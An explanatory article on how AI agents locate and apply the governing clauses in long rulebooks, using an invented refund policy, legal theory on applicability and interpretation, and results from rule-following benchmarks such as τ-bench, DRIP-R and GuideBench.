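# Finding the applicable rule in long rulebooks given to AI agents

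## Rulebooks for AI agents and the steps from a case to its rule

An AI agent is a language model that can act as well as write. A language model ("model" for short) takes in text and generates more text. A developer turns it into an agent by connecting it to tools, such as programs that look up orders or pay out refunds. To use a tool, the model writes a request known as a tool call. The surrounding software runs the program and adds the result to the model's text, and the model continues from there. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from the developer of the Claude models, defines agents as models "autonomously using tools in a loop".

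Companies and public bodies use AI agents for work that written rules govern, such as refunds, insurance claims and staff leave. They give the agent a rulebook, which is one or more documents in ordinary language whose clauses should govern what the agent does. The agent then receives a case, made up of facts and a request. The applicable rules are the clauses that together decide the case, including any exceptions, definitions and precedence clauses on which the answer depends. Customers who ask for a refund rarely cite these rules, so the agent has to find them.

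### Forms of rulebook, and three ways to deliver one

Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A page of a typical company handbook has roughly 400 or 500 tokens. The context window is the number of tokens a model can take in at once. The rules share that space with the conversation, the tool results and everything else the agent needs.

The simplest place for a rulebook is the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer puts in front of every conversation. Such rules can still be long. *RULEARENA* (Zhou, Hua and colleagues, 2024) gave models real airline, tax and basketball-transfer rules of up to 20,000 tokens directly in the prompt. Other organisations keep the rules in files, such as staff handbooks. The handbooks written for the tests in *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) run from 20 to 124 pages. Knowledge bases, the collections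 of articles that support staff consult, are larger still. The bank's knowledge base in *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) has 698 documents totalling about 195,000 tokens.

Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) introduced a newer form, the skill, which is a folder of instructions for one kind of task. When the agent starts up, its prompt contains only the name and a short description of each skill. If the model judges a skill relevant, it opens the skill's main file, which may point to others. In its *best practices* for skill authors, Anthropic recommends keeping the main file under 500 lines and moving the rest into separate files.

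All of these reach the model in one of three ways:

- **Whole in the prompt.** The developer pastes in the entire rulebook, and every clause is in front of the model from the start.
- **Through a retriever.** A search system picks out the passages that best match a query and places them in the prompt. The usual name for this is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.
- **As files that the agent opens.** The model starts with little more than file names or descriptions, and uses tool calls to search and read.

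Many products mix them. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, loads a file of project instructions at the start and leaves the agent to look up everything else. The balance has been moving towards files. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company cut over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newest models with no measurable loss on its coding tests, and advises developers to replace one central file with a tree of files that the agent loads when needed. Coding tests are a weak guide to refund decisions, though, because a capable model can often infer a deleted instruction from the surrounding code, whereas it can learn a shop's return period only from the shop's rules.

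### An invented refund policy

The policy below is an invented example. It shows five clauses of what would be a much longer document, so the numbering has gaps.

| Clause | Text | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | "Opened" describes any product with a broken manufacturer's seal, used or unused. | Definition |
| 4.1 | Private customers may return any item within 30 days of delivery for a full refund. | General rule |
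| 5.1 | Business customers may return any item within 14 days of delivery for a full refund. | Near-identical rule |
| 6.3 | For opened earphones, the shop gives store credit for half the purchase price and no refund. | Exception |
| 9.2 | Where section 6 conflicts with section 4 or 5, section 6 prevails. | Precedence clause |

Suppose a private customer writes in to ask for a refund on a pair of $80 earphones that arrived 20 days ago. The customer broke the seal to look at the colour but never put the earphones in.

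Clause 4.1 applies because it covers "any item" and 20 days is within its 30-day limit. Clause 6.3, a special rule for opened earphones, also applies, because clause 1.4, at the other end of the document, counts a product as opened once its seal is broken, even if nobody has used it. Clauses 4.1 and 6.3 give different results, and clause 9.2 gives priority to 6.3, so the right outcome is $40 in store credit. The applicable rules are therefore 1.4, 4.1, 6.3 and 9.2. Clause 5.1 is a distractor rule, which means it resembles an applicable clause but does not govern the case. It does not apply here because the customer is not a business.

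### Five steps and four kinds of error

An agent gets from the customer's message to the $40 credit in five steps, each of which can go wrong in different ways. It has to notice that a rule is needed, get the right clauses into its context, pick them out from the others, read them correctly, and do what they require.

A search error occurs when an applicable clause is missing from the text the model can see. A retriever might return clauses 4.1 and 6.3 but leave out 1.4, which mentions neither earphones nor refunds. The agent could then take "never put them in" to mean that the earphones are unopened, and refund $80. A selection error occurs when the model can see the clause but overlooks it or uses another. An agent with the whole policy in its prompt might stop at "any item" in clause 4.1 and refund $80, or apply clause 5.1 and refuse because 20 days is more than 14. Both are called applicability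 errors, because the agent decides the case without the right clause.

The other two kinds of error occur after the agent has the right clause. In an interpretation error, the agent misreads what the clause says or what its words cover. For example, it consults the definition of "opened", still treats the word as if it meant "used", and refunds $80. In an execution error, the agent reads everything correctly but then calculates or acts wrongly, for example by sending $40 to the customer's bank card instead of issuing store credit.

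Three of the four kinds of error can thus lead to the same $80 refund, so a developer can't tell from the amount alone whether to fix the search system, the layout of the policy or the wording of the definition. A correct outcome can also hide an error. If a private customer tries to return a sealed kettle after 35 days, clauses 4.1 and 5.1 both lead to a refusal, so an agent that relies on the business rule correctly refuses the return even though it has applied the wrong clause.

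The first step, noticing that a rule is needed, has no error type of its own because the effect of missing it depends on how the rulebook reaches the model. An agent that misses this step never opens a rulebook stored in a file, which is a search error, but the same lapse is a selection error if the whole rulebook is already in the prompt. Tests can easily leave this step out, because asking a model "which clause applies?" already tells it that a rule is needed.

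In *Lost in Implicit Routing*, Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) ran three models on 82 tasks for which they knew the relevant skills, then added irrelevant skills to the library. The agents opened 73.6% of the skills they needed when no irrelevant skills were added, but only 27.4% when 1,000 were added, and in 51.6% of those runs they opened no skill at all. When asked only to choose the relevant skills from the same library, without doing the task, the same models picked out 73.9%. They could still recognise most of the needed skills, but often failed to look for them while doing the task.

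However, skills are not quite the same as rules. Many contain know-how that a strong model can do without, and the share of tasks that the agents solved at least once in three tries fell less steeply, from 51.6% to 38.6%. Part of the drop in opened files may therefore be harmless. But an agent that skips a refund policy can't make up for it with what it already knows.

There is also evidence that finding a rule and following it are separate abilities. Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Use*, tested eight models on 177 tasks and scored separately whether the agent opened the relevant skill and how much of the prescribed procedure it then followed. Running inside Claude Code, GLM-5.1 opened the right skill in 32% of runs and Claude Opus 4.8 in 94%. In the runs where they opened it, both scored 0.638 out of 1 for following the procedure. The comparison is a little generous to GLM-5.1,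 since it may have recognised the skill on easier tasks. Even so, GLM-5.1's main problem was that it seldom opened the instructions, and a single overall score would have made it look bad at following them. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) likewise warns against blaming a skill's content for every failed run, because the guidance may be sound and the agent may have missed one of its conditions.

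### From ShARC to τ-bench

Early research on rule-following by language systems did not require them to find the applicable rule. *Interpretation of Natural Language Rules in Conversational Machine Reading* (Saeidi, Bartolo and colleagues, 2018) introduced ShARC, a dataset built from official rule texts on subjects such as benefits, grants and traffic law. In its main example, someone who works for an employer in Canada asks whether they must keep paying National Insurance, the British social security contribution. Under the rule, people who work for an employer outside the European Economic Area keep paying for the first 52 weeks. A system has to identify Canada as outside the area, detect that the length of the stay is missing, and request it before answering yes or no. ShARC contains 32,436 such exchanges, based on 948 snippets of rule text. Researchers still use it, for example in *Few-shot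 Policy (de)composition in Conversational Question Answering* (2025).

ShARC gives the system the relevant snippet in advance, so it is almost entirely a test of interpretation. The exception is a set of questions whose correct answer is "irrelevant" because the rule text has nothing to do with them. Saeidi and colleagues made these by pairing a snippet with a random question from a different document. Recognizing such a mismatch is much easier than telling a return rule for private customers from a return rule for businesses.

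*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024 by the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, shows what a wrong answer can cost. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt read in a reply from the chatbot on Air Canada's website that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. He bought two flights on that basis. The airline refused the refund because the bereavement policy on its website did not allow the reduced fare after travel. The chatbot's reply had included a link to that policy page.

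Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told Moffatt. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. It ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, of which $650.88 was damages. The case is now a stock example of a system that gets its owner's rules wrong, and Zhou and colleagues cite it as a reason for building their test. But Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so nobody can tell whether it was ever given the correct policy, and therefore which kind of error it made.

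A few months later, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test that much later work builds on. An agent plays a customer service representative for a shop or an airline, and a second model plays the customer. The agent can look up and change records through tool calls, and its system prompt contains the domain's policy. The researchers wrote 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks, each with only one correct final state of the database under the policy. Grading mainly compares the actual final state with the correct one, and also checks that the agent gave the customer any information the task required.

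Yao and colleagues also introduced a measure of reliability, pass^k, the probability that an agent completes a task in all of k independent attempts. If an agent succeeds in c out of n runs of a task, the estimate for that task is

$$\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

and the final figure is the average over all tasks. An agent that succeeds in three runs out of four has a pass^1 of 75%, which is the ordinary success rate, but a pass^2 of only 50%. The best model of the time, GPT-4o, reached a pass^1 of 61.2% on the shop tasks and 35.2% on the airline tasks. Its pass^8 on the shop tasks was below 25%.

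Surge AI, the company behind HANDBOOK.md, says these policies are three to five pages long, and all the tasks in a domain share the same one. The whole policy is in the prompt, so search errors cannot occur. The shop tasks may not require the policy. Deleting it from the prompt only lowered GPT-4o's success rate on those tasks from 61.2% to 56.8%, which suggests that the agent mostly relied on common sense about how shops work. The airline's rules on baggage and cancellations are harder to guess, and deleting the policy from the airline tasks cut the success rate from 33.2% to 10.8%.

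The researchers also read 36 shop runs in which GPT-4o had failed, and attributed about a quarter of the failures to wrong decisions about what the policy allowed. In one run, a customer wanted to exchange two items from an order. The policy permits only one exchange per order and tells the agent to collect all the items first. The agent exchanged one item straight away, so the customer could no longer exchange the other. This looks like a selection error, because the clause was in the prompt and the agent never mentioned it, but an agent that misread the clause as allowing one exchange per item would have left the database in the same state.

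## Telling which rule applies from telling what it means

An agent that wrongly refunds $80 for the earphones may have missed a clause or misread one. Counting these errors separately requires defining when a clause applies and where interpreting it begins.

A clause applies to a case when the facts meet its conditions, no exception excludes the case, and no higher-ranking, later or more specific clause overrides the clause.

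Clause 4.1 of the invented refund policy sets conditions on who returns the item and when, and the customer with the earphones meets both. The customer does not meet the first condition of clause 5.1, so there is no need to count the days.

Exceptions are harder to check. Clause 4.1 does not mention the exception for opened earphones in clause 6.3. To be sure that 4.1 applies, a reader has to know that no exception elsewhere in the policy overrides it, which can mean reading the whole document. The problem may be worse in law, because some legal philosophers think that nobody can list all the exceptions to a legal rule, a view Holton discusses in *The Exception Proves the Rule*. A shop can limit the problem by telling its agent to recognise only written exceptions and to refer any other apparent exception to staff.

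Displacement matters when two clauses cover the same case and give different results. Clause 9.2 settles the conflict between 4.1 and 6.3. Without it, a lawyer would use three old maxims: a higher rule beats a lower one, a later rule beats an earlier one, and a specific rule beats a general one. If the law entitles buyers of faulty goods to their money back, it outranks clause 6.3. If the shop issues a notice in December extending returns to 60 days, the notice replaces the 30 days in clause 4.1. Clause 6.3 is more specific than 4.1 because earphones are one kind of item. But the maxims can conflict. Suppose the December notice promises a full refund on "all electronics". It is later than clause 6.3 but less specific, and clause 9.2 doesn't help because it only ranks section 6 against sections 4 and 5. The policy doesn't settle this case, so a test author who picks an answer is adding a rule.

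Some cases fall under no clause. Suppose a parcel never arrives and the customer asks for a refund. Clause 4.1 covers returns and counts its 30 days from delivery, so it implies nothing about a parcel that was never delivered. If no other clause covers lost parcels, the correct answer to "which rule applies?" is "none", and a test has to accept that answer. By contrast, clause 4.1 applies to the kettle returned after 35 days. No clause expressly forbids that refund, but the refusal follows from the 30-day limit, which would be pointless if a return on day 35 earned the same refund. A careful drafter would add a clause sending every uncovered request to a manager, and that clause would then apply to the lost parcel.

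### Covering a case and governing it

Clause 4.1 covers the earphones but does not decide the case. The legal theorists José Juan Moreso and Pablo Navarro introduced terms for this difference in 1997. Navarro (2022) explains in *Presupuestos y consecuencias de la aplicabilidad* that a norm is internally applicable to the cases it regulates, and externally applicable to a case when judges must or may use it to justify their decision. Clause 4.1 is internally but not externally applicable to the earphones, because the agent must not base its decision on it. The three-part definition above is of external applicability.

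A valid rule can cover a case without being the one to apply, as *Applicability of Legal Norms* (2004) concludes. Article 79 of the Argentine Penal Code covers anyone who kills another person, but a court must not impose its penalty on someone who killed in self-defence. A rule can also apply to a case it does not cover. The Argentine Civil Code requires judges to use the rules on sales to fill gaps in its chapter on barter, although barter is not a sale. A shop could do the same for lost parcels by adopting the carrier's terms for anything its own policy leaves out.

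The legal theorist Jorge Rodríguez disagrees. He holds that the two kinds of applicability always coincide, so a norm that judges must not apply to a case does not really regulate it. On that view, clause 6.3 is part of clause 4.1, even though the drafter printed it elsewhere. Navarro replies with the example of an Argentine rule that barred couples from divorcing in the first three years of marriage. In 2013 a court in Bariloche held the rule inapplicable and granted a divorce. Navarro finds it artificial to say that the court narrowed the rule's scope to exclude one couple.

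For a test author, the dispute is about whether clause 4.1 belongs on the list of applicable rules for the earphones. It does if the list is meant to contain everything the decision depends on, since clause 9.2 makes no sense without the rule that 6.3 overrides. But the author should also note each clause's role, because an agent has understood the policy if it cites 4.1 as the rule 6.3 overrides, but not if it cites 4.1 as the reason for an $80 refund.

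Navarro also points out that a norm either regulates a case or does not, but external applicability is not always yes or no. A norm can be both applicable and inapplicable if two higher norms conflict on whether to apply it, and it is neither if no higher norm deals with the matter. For labelling, this means that "Does this clause cover the case?" always has a yes-or-no answer in principle, while "Does this clause govern the case?" may not, as with the December notice.

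### What the words of a rule cover

Interpretation is deciding what a clause means and which things its words cover. The standard example, from Hart's *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), is a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart argues that general words have a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases. Deduction can't settle those cases, because a ban on roller skates follows from the rule only once someone has decided that roller skates are vehicles.

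The refund policy has a penumbra too, since the definition in clause 1.4 doesn't settle whether a seal that came half unstuck in the post is "broken". A reader who reaches this question already has every relevant clause, so further searching won't help.

Sometimes a rule seems to need interpretation only because the reader hasn't found the relevant definition. Blackman (2010) jokingly points out in *The “No Vehicles in the Park” riddle solved by the U.S. Code* that American federal law defines "vehicle" as any contrivance used, or capable of being used, for transport on land. By that definition, skateboards, wheelchairs and electric scooters are all vehicles. A reader who has found it can classify a scooter without arguing about what "vehicle" means in ordinary English.

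*LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023), a large test of legal reasoning in language models, separates these skills. It sorts 162 tasks into six types, four of which follow a common American scheme for analysing a case. Its example is a lawsuit that depends on where a company has its "principal place of business". The company sells mostly in Texas, has its headquarters in California and runs a factory in Florida.

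- **Issue-spotting** means identifying the legal question, here the location of the principal place of business.
- **Rule-recall** means identifying the rule that answers it. In this case it is a Supreme Court decision, *Hertz Corp. v. Friend*, which points to the place from which senior officers direct the company.
- **Rule-application** means working out which facts matter under the rule. The chief executive and the board count as senior officers, and they work in California.
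- **Rule-conclusion** means stating the outcome, which is California.

The other two types are interpretation and rhetorical-understanding, which concerns the function of a legal argument.

Rule-recall mainly tests whether a model remembers American law from its training, whereas a shop's agent has to find a clause in a document it may never have seen. In the rule-conclusion tasks, the prompt supplies the rule, as *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) notes, so the model doesn't have to find it. The hearsay task, which *FramingQA* (2026) reuses to study how the wording of a question affects the answer, also starts from a known legal test. The model has to decide whether evidence meets the definition of hearsay, which is an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it asserts is true.

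The word "applicability" can also mislead. Guha and colleagues describe rule-application as "the analysis of rule applicability", but the lawyer has already chosen the rule by that stage. Much of what they call applicability is interpretation in the sense used above, so a model could do well on rule-application and still fail to find clause 6.3 in a long refund policy.

### The case of the e-scooter

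Suppose an agent controls the gate of Hart's park and has the rule in its prompt. Someone arrives on an e-scooter, which the park authority counts as a vehicle. The agent decides that an e-scooter is not a vehicle, ignores the rule and opens the gate. The agent is wrong about applicability as defined above, because it thinks a condition is unmet when it is met. But it is wrong only because it misunderstands the word "vehicle".

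This case suggests an argument that the two questions can't be separated. A clause applies only if the facts meet its conditions, and deciding whether they do always involves interpreting the words of those conditions. The facts aren't a neutral starting point either. *LexIssue* (2026), a test of whether models can identify the legal issues in Chinese civil cases, points to legal scholarship on how the relevance and description of facts often depend on legal judgement.

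Fuller (1958) replied to Hart in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* with the example of a group of patriots who want to put a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. He argued that nobody can tell whether the ban on vehicles covers the truck without asking what the ban is for. If he is right, even Hart's core cases depend on the rule's purpose, and an agent can't determine which rules apply by matching their words against the facts.

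Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, answers that the example only works because the words already mean something apart from the rule's purpose. The truck is troubling because it is a vehicle. If the patriots had wanted to plant a bed of poppies, nobody would have thought that the ban might stop them. Schauer prefers another of Fuller's examples, in which a traveller waiting for a late train falls asleep in a station that bans sleeping. The traveller is asleep, whatever the rule was meant to prevent. Tamanaha (2008), in *Revisting Hart v. Fuller*, sees what looks like a strong consensus on Hart's side. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No ambulances in the park?* draws a similar distinction for an ambulance answering an emergency call, since one can accept that the words exclude the ambulance and still think that the gatekeeper should let it in.

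Schauer's reply shows that a rule's words can have a scope independent of its purpose. It doesn't fully answer the first argument, because the agent still has to understand "vehicle" before it can see that the rule matters. The question of which rule applies therefore overlaps conceptually with the question of what the rule means.

A test can still separate the two errors by checking whether the agent considered the rule. If the agent considered the vehicle rule and decided that it doesn't cover a scooter, it made an interpretation error. If it never considered the rule, it made an applicability error, whether the rule was in the prompt or in a file the agent never opened.

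The e-scooter case is therefore an interpretation error as described, but small changes to the story would change the label. If the park's rulebook has a definition that includes scooters and the agent never looked at it, the agent has made an applicability error about the definition, and misreading "vehicle" is only a symptom. Testers therefore have to ask the question for each clause, not once for the whole case. If the agent instead thinks of scooters as toys, searches the files for "toys" and never sees the vehicle rule, it has made a search error, even though a belief about a word caused it. The label identifies the step that failed, which may not be where the underlying cause lies.

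In practice, agents don't always write down what they considered. When they haven't, a tester can give the agent the vehicle rule on its own and ask whether it covers the scooter. A wrong answer makes misreading the more likely explanation, while a correct one suggests that the agent had overlooked the rule.

### Policies with more than one defensible answer

All these labels depend on the case having a right answer, which real policies don't always provide. *DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on parts of Amazon's return policy that people can reasonably read in different ways. Two of the clauses raise problems of interpretation. One requires items to be in "original or unused condition" but doesn't define "unused". The other requires intact tags, seals and packaging but leaves it unclear whether one missing tag rules out a refund or only reduces it. A third clause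 leaves a gap in the rules, because it instructs customers not to combine items from different orders in one return but doesn't specify what happens if they do.

The researchers had a model write 500 return requests around such clauses and narrowed them to 40. They paired each request with ten invented customers, which gave 400 scenarios, and ran four models as the customer service agent. A conversation could end in seven ways, including a full refund, a partial refund, a refusal and a handover to a human. The four models all reached the same outcome in only 4.2% of scenarios, and reached four different outcomes in 13.3%.

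Requiring all four models to agree is a strict test, so comparing runs in pairs is fairer. Borkakoty and colleagues ran each model three times on 98 of the scenarios. Two runs of the same model agreed 44.7% of the time on average, ranging from 28.6% for gpt-oss-120b to 69.5% for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 agreed with each other only 21.1% of the time, and models from different developers agreed 26.7% of the time. The models therefore have their own tendencies, but the outcome also depends heavily on chance, including random variation in what the simulated customer wrote.

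None of this shows how often ordinary returns are ambiguous, because the researchers chose the tasks partly for how much a model's answers varied. They had a model resolve 60 candidate tasks three times each, kept the 35 on which its answer changed at least once, and added five on which it stayed the same.

Expert annotators provided the better evidence that the policy itself is unclear. They read ten of the tasks alongside the policy, without seeing any model's answer, and marked every outcome that a customer service agent might plausibly choose. They found 4.1 plausible outcomes per task on average, and disagreed about at least one outcome in nine of the ten tasks. When the researchers added an explicit rule for each ambiguity, the agents' average score for adherence to the policy rose by a modest 0.26 on a five-point scale. Another model awarded this score, which reflects how well the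 policy supported the agents' decisions, not whether the agents now agreed.

DRIP-R accepts that several outcomes may be defensible. Most tests of agents have a single answer key, and there an unclear policy can make a sensible decision look like a mistake. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, looked for such cases in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Before looking at any runs, Cao checked each clause of the airline and shop policies with four questions:

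- Does the clause cover this scenario at all?
- Does it deal with edge cases?
- Does it combine unambiguously with other clauses?
- Does it rely on an unstated assumption?

This produced 17 "loopholes", points where the text would let a competent agent justify more than one action. Fifteen were in the airline policy and two in the shop policy. Cao sorts loopholes into five types, some about which rule applies and others about what a rule means.

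| Type of loophole | Example | Question left open |
|---|---|---|
| No clause on the scenario | The airline bars changes to basic economy flights, but has no clause on cancelling and rebooking instead | Applicability |
| No clause on an edge case | A new flight costs the same as the old one: must the customer still provide a payment method? | Applicability |
| Conflicting clauses | Clauses 4.1 and 6.3 of the refund policy, if clause 9.2 did not exist | Applicability |
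| Undefined precondition | A customer may cancel within 24 hours of booking, but is exactly 24 hours still in time? | Interpretation |
| Unclear combination | A basic economy customer may upgrade the cabin, and economy customers may change flights. May one customer do both in turn? | Applicability |

Cao then examined four runs per task by each of three models, GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3. Five of the loopholes affected scoring, on seven of the 50 airline tasks. The shop tasks were unaffected because the shop's software blocks the disputed actions anyway.

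One of the seven tasks concerns compensation for a delayed flight. The policy lets the agent offer a certificate "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". It is unclear whether the customer must change or cancel to qualify. Under the answer key, they need not, and the correct outcome is a $150 certificate with the booking unchanged. All 12 runs failed. In one of them, GPT-5 followed the stricter reading and changed the flights before issuing a $150 certificate. The run scored zero because the flight change left the database in a different state from the one in the key. Not every failure on this task was so unfair, since three of Kimi's four runs ended in repeated tool errors.

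Agents succeeded in 37% of runs on the seven affected tasks and 51% on the rest. GPT-5, the strongest of the three models on the unaffected tasks, had by far the largest gap, with 32.1% on the affected tasks and 64.5% on the rest. The other two each dropped about five points. Cao argues that if the affected tasks were merely difficult, they should have lowered the strongest model's score the least. That is reasonable, but the gap should be read with caution because there are only seven affected tasks. Cao also confirmed loopholes only on tasks where at least one run had failed, and selecting tasks this way automatically lowers the affected group's score.

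Later revisions to the test support Cao's diagnosis better than the scores do. Sierra, the company that maintains the test, revised 29 of the 50 airline tasks for the next version, τ³-bench, including all seven that Cao had identified, but left the policy unchanged. Two of the tasks depend on the cabin upgrade in the last row of the table. In the new version, one customer asks to upgrade and then change flights, which the agent should allow according to the answer key. The other customer refuses any upgrade, and the agent should deny the flight change.

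Cao overstates the conflict by calling these opposite answers to the same question. Both answers would follow from a rule against suggesting the upgrade unless the customer asks for it, and Cao proposes such a rule. But the policy doesn't contain one, so whoever writes the next task has to guess.

### A procedure for labelling cases

Test authors can catch many of these problems before they run any agents. The following procedure combines Cao's check of the clauses with independent labelling by two people.

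1. **Check the policy.** Put Cao's four questions to every clause. If the organisation can change the policy, it should repair the unclear clauses now, since one added sentence can settle many future cases.
2. **List the applicable rules.** A reader who knows the rulebook writes down every clause on which the decision depends, the role of each and the correct outcome. "No rule applies" is a valid entry.
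3. **Repeat the work independently.** A second reader does the same without seeing the first list or any agent's answer.
4. **Compare the clauses and the outcomes separately.** Two readers can reach the same outcome through different clauses, or read the same clauses differently.
5. **Sort the disagreements.** If one reader simply missed a clause and accepts it once the other points it out, correct the list and keep the case. If both have considered the same clauses and still disagree, move the case to a separate set that accepts every defensible answer, or remove it.

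A simple measure of how far two lists A and B agree is the Jaccard similarity, the number of entries they share divided by the number that appear on either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose the first reader lists clauses 1.4, 4.1, 6.3 and 9.2 for the earphones, and the second lists the same clauses except 1.4. The similarity is 3/4, or 0.75. Borkakoty and colleagues used the same measure on the outcomes their annotators ticked, and got an average of 0.46.

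The last step is needed because you can't tell from the number alone why readers disagree. The second reader will probably accept clause 1.4 on seeing it, which would mean they had overlooked it. If the readers disagree about whether a half-unstuck seal is "broken", showing them the clause again won't resolve the disagreement, and the case belongs in the separate set.

The same mistake can also appear on both lists. If both readers stop reading at "any item" in clause 4.1, they will agree on a refund of $80, and this becomes more likely as the rulebook gets longer. Cao recommends keeping disputed cases in the test and reporting their scores separately. Customers will bring such cases to the agent anyway, and a test without them can't show whether the agent makes up an answer or asks a colleague.

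## Building test cases whose applicable rules are known

The rulebook and cases chosen before labeling determine whether a correct answer is good evidence that the agent found the right clause.

### Real, invented and altered rulebooks

A real rulebook has the length, cross-references and untidy wording that agents will encounter at work. But if it has been public for years, a model may remember it from training and answer without looking anything up. An invented rulebook avoids that problem, and its author knows every clause, but people tend to invent short, sensible rules. Yao and colleagues drew on common sense to write τ-bench's policies, which may be why GPT-4o did almost as well on the retail tasks without the policy as with it.

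The compromise is to take a real rulebook and change its thresholds, names or rules. This keeps the realistic structure but makes an agent's memory of the original unreliable. An author who changes a return period in one clause also has to change every other clause that repeats or depends on it, or the rulebook will contradict itself.

### Rules that a model can't guess

*GuideBench* (Diao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,272 tasks built around 537 rules for work such as comparing product listings, applying coupons and choosing replies to customers. GPT-4o got 86.5% of the tasks right with the rules in its prompt and 80.9% without them. It could answer most of them from general knowledge or by picking the most plausible option, so a correct answer to one of those is weak evidence that it used a rule. A test author can find such cases by running every case several times without the rulebook,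 and can then change the ones the model still gets right.

GuideBench also includes rule updates, in which a language model rewrites a rule so that the right answer changes. Two listings might count as the same product under one version of the rules and as different products under the next. Updates are most useful when the agent is tested on the same case under both versions and gets credit only if it answers both correctly. Diao and colleagues report their main results by task type rather than rule version, so those results don't show how often models gave the outdated answer after an update.

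DeepSeek-R1, the best model on the coupon tasks, scored 65.4%, and shuffling the order of the rules made no difference. Its score rose to 86.5% when the researchers rewrote the rules by hand as equations, so much of the difficulty was in turning the rules into a calculation. A test of whether agents find the right clause should therefore keep the arithmetic easy.

Changing a rule can remove the help a model gets from memory, but it can also make the rule contradict what the model learned in training. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, separated these two effects using computer programs. They gave 11 models short programs and the formal rules of the programming language, and asked for the final value of each variable. In one variant, they swapped the meanings of familiar symbols, so that "+" meant subtraction. In another, they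 replaced the symbols with letters from the rarely seen Caucasian Albanian script and defined those letters in the rules.

| Model | Normal symbols | Unfamiliar letters | Swapped meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 93% | 72% | 21% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 84% | 41% |
| GPT-5-mini | 99% | 94% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 94% | 97% |

Most models did much better with symbols they had hardly ever seen than with familiar symbols that had new meanings. They could read the notation, since nearly all of them matched rules to plain-English descriptions almost perfectly. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score barely dropped on these short programs, but on long, machine-generated ones it fell from 69% to 26% when the symbols' meanings were swapped. Models are much less used to a particular return period than to the meaning of a plus sign, so these drops don't show how far scores would fall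 on company policies. The test design still applies to those policies, because renaming a product and reversing a rule are different tests, and an author should report them separately.

Changing a threshold tests whether an agent read the rule only if the facts of the case fall between the old value and the new one. For example, the author might shorten the return period in clause 4.1 of the refund policy from 30 days to 23. A private customer who returns a sealed kettle after 20 days gets a refund under either version, so the case doesn't show whether the agent read the clause. If the customer returns it after 27 days, an agent that follows the clause refuses the refund, while one that relies on the usual 30 days grants it.

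### A complete and minimal set of gold rules

The gold rules of a test case are the applicable rules that its authors fix in advance. The set should be complete, so that no other clause would overturn the outcome, and minimal, so that it contains nothing the decision doesn't depend on. Otherwise, the test can penalise an agent for correctly citing a clause that the set omits or correctly leaving out one that it shouldn't include.

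To check completeness, a second reader can take the proposed outcome and look through the rest of the rulebook for any clause that would change it. To check minimality, the author can delete one clause at a time from the policy and decide the case again. For the earphones, this gives:

| Deleted clause | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 1.4 (definition of "opened") | Unclear, because the customer broke the seal but never used them |
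| 4.1 (30 days, private customers) | Still $40 in store credit |
| 5.1 (14 days, business customers) | Still $40 in store credit |
| 6.3 (opened earphones) | $80 refund |
| 9.2 (section 6 prevails) | Unclear, because 4.1 and 6.3 conflict |

The deletion test correctly excludes clause 5.1, but it would also exclude clause 4.1, which belongs on the list because clause 6.3 overrides it. The author can decide not to penalise agents that omit clause 4.1.

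Distractor rules need the same care. Thimmaiah and colleagues used multiple-choice questions to check that models understood their notation, and drew the wrong options from the same family of rules wherever possible. If they had chosen the options at random, a model could have found the right one just by matching symbols. Similarly, a good distractor in a policy shares most of its wording with a gold rule but doesn't apply because of one condition that the facts clearly settle. It should also lead to a different outcome, because otherwise nobody will notice when an agent uses it. Clause 5.1 meets both requirements for the earphones. After adding a distractor, the author has to decide the case again, since the new clause can accidentally create a real conflict.

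Expected answers can be wrong even after careful checking. For τ-bench, Yao and colleagues ran every shop task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and checked the tasks that it rarely or never solved. *PolicyBank* (2026) reports that later audits still found answers that contradict the benchmark's own policy. In one, the expected action is to cancel insured flights for a reason that the insurance doesn't cover. Cao distinguishes such errors, which call for a new answer, from ambiguous clauses, which call for a clearer policy or several accepted answers.

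Failed runs are a good place to look for both. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) gives a rubric for sorting them. A reviewer first checks whether the agent clearly broke the written policy, and if so counts the failure as genuine. The reviewer attributes the failure to the test only if the agent complied with the policy, reasonably met the customer's request and failed because of a flaw in the task or the answer key.

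### Cases in which the agent should stop

Some cases should end with a refusal, a handover to a colleague or the finding that no rule applies, as with the lost parcel. Without them, a test can't detect an agent that agrees to every request. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran two models on τ²-bench and counted how often they changed the database when they should have changed nothing. Without added safeguards, this happened in 19.3% of the airline runs and 0.8% of the shop runs. Im suggests the gap reflects the tasks, because few shop tasks call for a refusal.

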